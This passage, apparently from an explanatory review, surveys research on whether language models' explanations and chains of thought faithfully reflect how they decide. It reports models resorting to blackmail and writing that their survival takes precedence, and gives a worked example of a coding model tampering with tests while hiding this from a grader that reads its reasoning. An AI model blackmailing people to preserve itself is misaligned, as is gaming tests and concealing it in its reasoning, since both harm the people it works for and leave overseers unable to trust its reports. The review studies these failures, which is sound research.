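This limits what researchers can learn from training models to mention the right things. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning inserted material if and only if the material changed its decision. This could make explanations more useful, but a model could also earn much of the reward by learning that expert opinions usually change its answers and that details such as the colour of the user's car usually don't.

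### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation can be useful even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it. Suppose a model assesses a patient for heart disease, and its explanation gives her age as the deciding factor. If the explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict the model's assessment of a younger patient with the same symptoms. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this with normalized simulatability gain. A second model is shown the original answer and predicts the first model's answer to an altered question. The measure captures how much the explanation improves these predictions.

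Models' explanations of their own answers contained useful information. They helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. The paper presents this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings. Morris and colleagues compared choosers with observers in much the same way.

But a model could have this advantage without using the calculation that produced a particular answer. If training has made it sensitive to age in medical questions, this could lead it both to judge older patients differently and to mention age when asked for an explanation. The explanation would then be a good guide to its future answers, but it might be wrong about a particular patient if the model's answer actually depended on blood pressure.

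*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a related test, asking models to edit a text in a way that would change their own decision about it and then checking whether the decision changes. Larger models did better. Prompting the models with the help of rationales made the edits smaller and closer to what people thought was important. A reader who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred these, even though they changed the models' decisions less reliably.

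In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about themselves, and used experiments to find the right answers. In one task, a multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: A." The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and if so, to what. The researchers then trained a different model to make the same predictions about the first model.

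| Model making predictions about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Altering internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right in every detail. The untrained model did badly partly because it predicted a change in its answer only 8.6 percent of the time, although removing the hint changed about half the answers. A model might not use whatever information it has about itself unless someone trains it to.

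The difference between the first two rows is evidence of privileged access, though perhaps of a fairly ordinary kind. Hints probably matter most on questions a model can't answer without them. Qwen3-8B is well placed to predict which questions those are for itself, because it has the same knowledge as the model it is predicting. It could do this by working out what it would say without the hint, rather than by examining how the hint affected its answer.

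Another of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that much of the advantage comes from being similar to the model being described, not from being the same model. They trained several models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represented. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The less similar Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored between 63.9 and 74.1, and did better when the researchers first aligned its internal values with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

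Li and colleagues also trained one copy of each model to explain another copy, which they kept frozen, so by the end of training the explainer was describing an earlier version of itself.

### Reports that change with the wording

Some explanations describe a model's condition rather than its reasons, such as being stuck or uncertain. Szeider tested whether such statements change when only the description of the situation changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and then required something new. At each step, they rated how unpleasant their processing was from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that supposedly reset their internal state but did not help with the task.

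After a model used the tool, its next rating averaged 1.17 points lower. Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (5) to "cautiously optimistic" (3). But no model completed the task in any of the study's 200 runs. Telling the models to ignore the tool's language and rate only their progress didn't remove the effect in Gemini or Grok, while Opus stopped using the tool.

The drop in ratings may partly reflect when the models used the tool. Its description included an instruction to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it mainly when their ratings were unusually high and would soon have fallen anyway. Szeider replies that ratings fell less after models used a neutral tool for checking the system's status. This only partly answers the objection, because nothing in the neutral tool's description linked it to strain. A comparison of whole sessions is more convincing. From the first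 ten steps to the late part of the session, Opus's ratings rose by 1.60 points with the neutral tool and by 0.65 with the reset tool. Ratings also rose less with the reset tool in the other three models, though the difference was slight in Gemini.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models' internal states may have stayed the same while their reports changed to fit the description of a reset. Or the description may have changed the internal states and the reports may have reflected that change accurately, just as a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill isn't misreporting her pain. The experiment can't decide between these interpretations because the description is part of the text the model processes, so nobody can change it and be sure that everything else inside the model stays the same. In either case, a developer shouldn't treat a calmer rating as a sign that the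 task is going well.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also questions models' explanations of their mistakes. Six models guessed which of several answers a seventeen-year-old had written, then explained their guesses after learning the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotyping" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and in the passages the researchers read, it used the word to describe its own reasoning. Yet in one version of the test it was the least accurate model and the most confident. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model made its guess.

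That conclusion doesn't follow from the pattern. If DeepSeek V4 relied most on stereotypes, it was right to mention them most. The findings show that a fluent diagnosis is no sign of good judgment, but a system that judges badly can still give an accurate diagnosis. They also don't establish whether the model detected its reliance on stereotypes or inferred it after learning that it had guessed wrong.

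### Changing the values inside the model

The cleanest way to test whether a statement is a report is to change the hidden process behind it. Researchers can hardly do this with people, but they can do it with a language model, at least on a small scale.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the activity of one of their own neurons, the simple units that make up much of the network. When the models read ordinary text, their reports closely matched the neuron's activity. When the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a different number while the model was running, many of the reports no longer matched.

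Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. Suppose a neuron is usually active when the text mentions a city. A model can learn to report high activity whenever the word "Rome" appears, without reading the neuron. Its reports will be accurate until someone switches the neuron off. Bypass was most common for neurons in the later layers of the network and for words well before the question. But for some early-layer neurons near the question, the correlation between the reports and the altered values was as high as 0.86.

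The researchers then included altered values in the training:

total loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on altered values + β × drift

Training minimises the total loss. The weight w balances the two kinds of error, and the last term discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Because the altered values were random, the model couldn't infer them from the text. The training repaired most of the bypass without making reports of natural values less accurate, and it helped with unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers outside the training.

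Both tests are necessary, because a model that passes only with natural values may be guessing from the text, and one that passes only with altered values may just be detecting that something is odd. Even a model that passes both is far from being able to explain why it chose New York, because an expert's influence probably involves more than one neuron, and a user who asks about that influence doesn't know which neurons to ask about.

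Eftekharizadeh looked inside models to see whether the expert's opinion influenced their explanations. Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and changed which option the expert had named, so any effect on the explanation couldn't come from a change in the answer. The next test was whether internal values left over from answering the question affected the explanation.

Copying internal values from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the probabilities for the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying values from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Inserting values from another run therefore disturbed the explanation, but what those values represented about the expert made almost no difference.

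A second method was to find a pattern in the internal values that encoded which option the expert had named. This pattern identified the option almost perfectly. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it changed the next-word probabilities, but only about 0.3 percent as much as changing the expert's opinion did. The study then repeated the procedure after scrambling the labels for which option the expert had named. Erasing the resulting meaningless pattern had 61 to 76 percent as much effect as erasing the original one. The internal values contained the information about the expert, but there was no good evidence that the model used it in that form to produce its explanation.

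One additional model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed a test of this kind, but the researcher had changed its internal values about three to twelve times as much as in the comparison conditions. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these experiments neither establish access nor rule it out. The explanation might use the expert's influence through an untested part of the network. The model can also read the expert's opinion directly from the prompt, so its explanation could change with that opinion without using anything left over from the decision.

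Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, had more success by creating models whose self-descriptions differed in accuracy. They assigned random preferences to 100 fictional characters and trained a model to choose on their behalf. For example, it learned to pick washing machines for Gregor Samsa, who might care a lot about noise and little about price. The training examples showed only the characters' choices, not their preferences. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then asked it in a separate conversation to state those weights.

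After 1,000 steps of training, the model chose well, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, its choices were slightly better and the correlation had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe its preferences. Because the preferences were random, the model couldn't have inferred them from common sense.

Atkinson and colleagues call a model's self-description faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Other researchers often use "faithfulness" to cover both. An accurate reconstruction would be faithful in Atkinson and colleagues' sense without being grounded.

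To look for grounding, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character. One model in each pair started from the early stage of training and the other from the late stage, so both chose well but only one described itself accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to describing, then measured how similar the two patterns were, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

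The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the weights that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Recovering the same share of the effect took 8 to 12 times as many sets of weights in inaccurate models as in accurate ones. The accurate models also seemed to store the preferences in earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can reach the preferences there.

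This is good evidence that the accurate descriptions and the choices had a shared source, but not quite evidence that the model can say why it made a particular choice. The researchers asked about preferences in a new conversation, where the model had no earlier decision to look back on. Similarly, a woman could correctly say that she hates working late and still be wrong about why she refused a promotion.

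The scores also overlapped considerably. Some accurate models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models may have reached correct descriptions of themselves by an ungrounded route. A low score therefore isn't strong evidence against a model's account of itself, and the method works better for comparing groups of models than for judging one. A bank with a single model that refuses loans would need to judge that one model, and its explanations would be far less tidy than five numbers for a washing machine.

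## When an AI system's stated reasons change what it does

The model wrote its remark about New York's colder winters after giving its answer, so the remark couldn't have influenced the answer. Many current models, however, write out their reasoning before the final answer, in what is called a chain of thought. A reason stated there can affect the answer even if it doesn't describe anything that happened earlier.

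### From output to input

Each forward pass takes as input the user's question and everything the model has written so far. When a user asks which city is furthest north, a model might be equally likely to begin its reasoning with "Rome" or "New York." The software picks one at random. If it picks "New York," the model may continue with "has very cold winters," and that sentence becomes part of the input to every later forward pass. By the time the model answers, the sentence may have made "New York" the most likely choice, even if winters played no part in the calculation before the model wrote about them.

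A researcher can insert a sentence into a model's reasoning, and the model will usually carry on as if it had written the sentence itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model an instruction to leave out Lincoln. The model attributed the instruction to the user when it was in the user's message, but wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" when the same instruction was in its own reasoning.

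If a woman tells her husband on Sunday that she will refuse a promotion, she still remembers on Monday that she said so. A model's remark normally affects only the conversation that contains it, though a memory file can carry it into later ones or developers can use it in training.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced tests that researchers still build on. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks, then altered the text in four ways. They cut it short and asked for an answer immediately, put a mistake into one sentence and let a model continue from there, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

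In one algebra question, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly reasoned that 7.2 percent of the people own at least four. When its reasoning was altered to use 20 percent instead of 24, the model continued from the error and got 6 percent. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent. The false step had clearly influenced its answer.

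The reasoning mattered much more in some tests than in others. In the table, dependence is roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the text or added a mistake, averaged over the places where they did this.

| Test | Dependence, text cut short | Dependence, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
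| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved their accuracy, so text can influence a model's answers without improving them. Larger models mostly relied less on their reasoning, perhaps because they could often answer without it.

Rows of dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation that comes with a longer text can't explain why reasoning helped this model. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that useful information was hidden in the choice of words.

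Researchers can now detect effects too small to change the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls when its reasoning is altered. If corrupting the reasoning lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3, even if the model still gives the same answer. Rewording the reasoning should leave the score near zero.

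Deleting a model's stated reasons also removes its usual format, which can make the reasons look more important than they are. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Without any reasoning, the model intervened almost every time, so a simple deletion test would suggest that its reasons mattered enormously. The effect was smaller in a comparison with neutral filler, where keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions modestly back toward the ones the model made with all of it.

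Replacing the text avoids this problem, but the new text may itself state the decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces a navigation model's whole chain of thought with a fixed passage that describes a right-turn exit and ends with the decision to turn right. The visual input and instructions stay the same, so any change in the model's decision must come from the passage. But a model that turned right might only have copied the last line. To test whether the description of the exit mattered, the researchers would have to leave out the stated decision.

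*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps at different positions and deletes everything after them, so the model can't correct the error in a later step. It uses only questions that the model originally answered correctly, so it provides little evidence about how reasoning leads models to wrong answers.

### Reasoning that comes after the decision

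A model may choose an answer before it starts to reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's internal activations whether it would use an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering those activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

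*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined whether reasoning affects which requests a model refuses. Turning reasoning on left the outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. The researchers also stopped the reasoning at various points and generated eight final responses from each. The more evenly these split between refusing and not refusing, the more open they considered the decision to be. Even when the model had written very little, later reasoning rarely reversed the decision. The paper concludes that the reasoning is largely rationalization.

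That may be too strong. Nobody needs to deliberate about a request for help with building a bomb, and the paper accepts that some prompts are this clear. Even good reasoning would leave those outcomes unchanged. The 3 to 30 percent that did change could include many of the difficult requests.

*Thought Branches* (2025) tested a stated motive more directly. In its scenarios, models resort to blackmail, and some write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers removed these sentences and had the models continue writing, repeating the process whenever the idea came back. The idea was usually gone after one to four rounds. Removing it changed the final decision by only 0.001 to 0.003 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A change in the chance of blackmail from 50 to 54 percent would give a value of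 about 0.003.

This is close to the test Mills needed for his account of real motives, since it shows whether particular words controlled the act, and here they apparently didn't. The paper also takes the result as a challenge to the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. But a tendency to protect itself could lead a model both to write about survival and to plan the blackmail, and deleting the sentence would leave that tendency in place.

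### What the text can leave out

Even when changing a model's reasoning changes its answer, something else may also have influenced the answer. For example, a multiple-choice question might include a hint that the answer is B, and the model's reasoning might support B without mentioning the hint. A researcher could run four versions of the question 100 times each and count how often the model chooses B.

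| | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning kept | 90 | 50 |
| Reasoning removed | 50 | 10 |

Removing the reasoning lowers the count from 90 to 50, so the reasoning has an effect. Removing the hint lowers the count just as much, but a reader couldn't learn about the hint from the reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this kind of failure and proposes that a question should influence the answer through the reasoning rather than directly. The hint in the table fails this requirement because it makes B more likely even when the reasoning doesn't change.

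A model could meet the requirement and still leave out the hint, though. The hint might affect the answer only by leading the model to write arguments for B, so all of its influence would pass through reasoning that doesn't mention it. Nisbett and Wilson's students were in a similar position if they found a teacher's accent irritating because they disliked him. Lanham and colleagues wrote that each of their tests can rule out one kind of failure but can't prove that reasoning is faithful.

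### Stating a reason and then choosing

If stated reasons shape what a model does, a model that has just stated one should be more likely to act on it. Hao and colleagues tested this with fifty requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had an item that the models normally included more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a sentence about leaving that item out, giving either a plausible or an extreme reason. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked why the item was missing.

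| Model | Still listed the item, plausible reason | Still listed the item, extreme reason | Acknowledged the plausible reason | Acknowledged the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted sentences clearly changed the lists, but each contained an instruction as well as a reason. The two Qwen models followed the instruction about equally often whichever reason came with it, so the instruction may have caused most of the change. A sentence that mentioned the pseudoscientists without telling the model to avoid Einstein would have been a better test of whether the reason had an effect.

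The models often gave unrelated explanations for the missing item, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. But the researchers appear to have asked why the item was missing even when the model had listed it. If so, DeepSeek-R1 could have acknowledged the plausible reason in as many as 63 percent of the cases where it had left the item out. Even then, it would have acknowledged the extreme reason in no more than 7 percent of such cases.

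*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used dilemmas in which a model could either prioritize protecting a particular subject or compare the physical consequences of two actions. Inserting reasoning that prioritized protection made the model more likely to choose protection. Giving models more time to think gave them more opportunities to state this priority, but it didn't simply strengthen the tendency. Longer reasoning may also have made them compare the consequences more carefully.

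In both of those experiments, researchers supplied the reason. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model writes its own arguments, but they measured attitudes rather than actions. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to disregard the essay and give its true opinion of him. Its ratings moved strongly toward the essay's position.

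In a second study of 900 runs, some prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. Others said that it could choose, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. Compared with essays on an unrelated subject, favourable essays raised the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations when the model was under orders and by 1.24 when it supposedly had a choice. Unfavourable essays lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively.

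Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift could occur because models tend to continue in the tone of the text they already have. They interpret the effect of choice as something like the human drive for consistency, and found that the quality of the essays didn't explain it. But a program that predicts text could produce this effect without that drive, because people who choose to praise a politician usually like him more than people whose boss made them do it. A high rating is therefore a better guess after a free choice. Bem thought that people draw the same inference about themselves. The experiment in 39 laboratories found little effect of choice on people's attitudes, which weakens the comparison with humans.

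*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles models state with the choices they make in concrete cases. In one example, a GPT model said social patterns would not override its own preferences in choosing someone to date, but it changed its choice when the prompt described such a pattern. A stated principle can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will choose. The example doesn't show whether stating the principle had any effect.

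There is little direct evidence on this point. A better experiment would have a model state a principle in a random half of the runs, then give it the same new decision in every run. Additional runs could present the same principle as someone else's opinion, to test whether it matters that the model stated it.

### Introspective coupling

Training can also make a model's explanations match its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) mainly trained Qwen3-8B on the task Li and colleagues had used, in which a model predicts how its answer would change without a hint.

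The researchers worked out the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and did not update them as training went on. They also penalised the model for drifting away from its original answers:

total loss = error on explanations + λ × drift in behaviour

The weight λ sets how strongly the training limits changes in the model's behaviour. The behaviour could therefore still change a little, although the explanations the model learned from were fixed.

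This movement made some of the explanations out of date. Say the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. It learned to write that removing the hint would change its answer to B. By the end of training, it might answer B either way, and the correct explanation would be that removing the hint would not change its answer.

When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent in a task about whether telling a story in the first or third person changed the model's moral judgment, and 63 percent in a task about whether a user's stated role changed whether it refused a request. Without the penalty for drift, the behaviour changed much more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

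This match could instead have arisen because the model's behaviour moved to fit its explanations, or because the new behaviour was easier to explain. To check the second possibility, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the new model correctly 78.5 percent of the time, no better than the new model explained the original, while the new model explained itself correctly about 88 percent of the time.

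Another experiment is better evidence of whether explanations follow behaviour or shape it, because the researchers changed the behaviour separately. They taught a model particular answers to nonsense questions about subjects such as "pseudoalloy microphases," but trained it to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. It then gave correct explanations for 90.5 percent of the nonsense questions it had studied and 79.8 percent of new ones. Its explanations also followed its behaviour when more realistic training, such as on warm and empathetic conversations, shifted how it already behaved.

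The model's behaviour showed little sign of following its explanations. In one version, all the training explanations came from a Llama model that often behaved differently from Qwen. The trained Qwen model still matched the original Qwen's behaviour about 80 percent of the time and Llama's about 55 percent, much as it did when none of the explanations came from Llama. Because the penalty was holding the model's behaviour in place, this result doesn't show that explanations never affect behaviour. Without the penalty, training on explanations changed the model's behaviour considerably, but didn't make it agree with the explanations.

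Guo and colleagues also copied internal values from one question to another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. Across places in the network, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the answers and explanations came to share some of their computation. The evidence was weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which is what its explanation has to name. For that answer, the two effects were correlated only when the researchers copied values in one direction.

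It isn't clear when coupling occurs. In one experiment, it occurred only when at least 70 percent of the training explanations fit the model's current behaviour. Yet faster learning made the coupling stronger even as the behaviour moved further from those explanations. Each model also learned about only one kind of cue. These explanations are more like predictions than memories because, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, a model could work out what it would do without recalling anything it had done.

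### When someone grades the reasoning

Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's output and training makes high-scoring output more likely. If the grader has access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes there can raise its score.

Suppose a coding model earns one point when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60 percent of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. The developers deduct half a point if the model's reasoning mentions tampering. Honest work then earns 0.6 points on average and open tampering earns 0.5, but tampering without mentioning it earns a full point. The deduction therefore discourages mentioning the tampering more than it discourages the tampering itself.

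Mills thought that children learn which motives are acceptable from what their parents tell them off for, and a grader could teach a model in much the same way. Consistent with this, Qwen3-235B acknowledged a presentable reason for leaving out Einstein far more often than it acknowledged hating humans, although the experiment doesn't show that training caused the difference. Reasoning written to please a grader can still influence the answer, so it might pass an alteration test.

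OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI's own training hasn't always met this guideline. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses recent OpenAI models whose graders saw chains of thought during some of their training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

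### Correcting the explanation or the conduct

When a model's explanation doesn't match the process behind its output, developers can correct either the explanation or the model's conduct. In Anscombe's example, a detective who wrongly records what a shopper buys corrects his list, while a shopper whose basket doesn't match his shopping list corrects what is in the basket.

Suppose a bank's model refused a woman a loan in March because of her postcode, but the explanation it generated was that her income was too low. The developers could train the model to give the postcode as the reason. The woman would then learn why she was refused, and auditors would know what to fix. Or the developers could change how the model decides, so that income matters and the postcode doesn't. The explanation that her income was too low would still be false about the March decision, but it would be a good guide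 to the next one, so she could sensibly look for a better-paid job.

OpenAI uses written safety policies to shape what its models do. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini says that these models can reason about the policies when they respond to potentially unsafe requests. If this works, someone who knows the policies can predict what the models will refuse. She still can't assume that the policies explain a past refusal, which might have depended on a single alarming word.

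So diagnosing a past output requires an explanation that tracks the process behind it. Such an explanation can also help predict future outputs, and so can making the model's conduct conform to a principle. The explanation goes out of date if the process changes, unless the explanation changes too, as it did for Guo and colleagues. The principle helps only while the model keeps to it, which the GPT model in the dating example did not.

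A training method that rewards only agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour can change either one. Guo and colleagues kept the behaviour close to its starting point, so training had to change mostly the explanations. If they had kept the explanations fixed instead, the behaviour could have changed to match them. A bank that trained its model this second way could rerun the March application and get a refusal that really did depend on income, as the explanation stated. But to find out why the bank refused the woman in March, the auditors would need a copy of the model as it was then.
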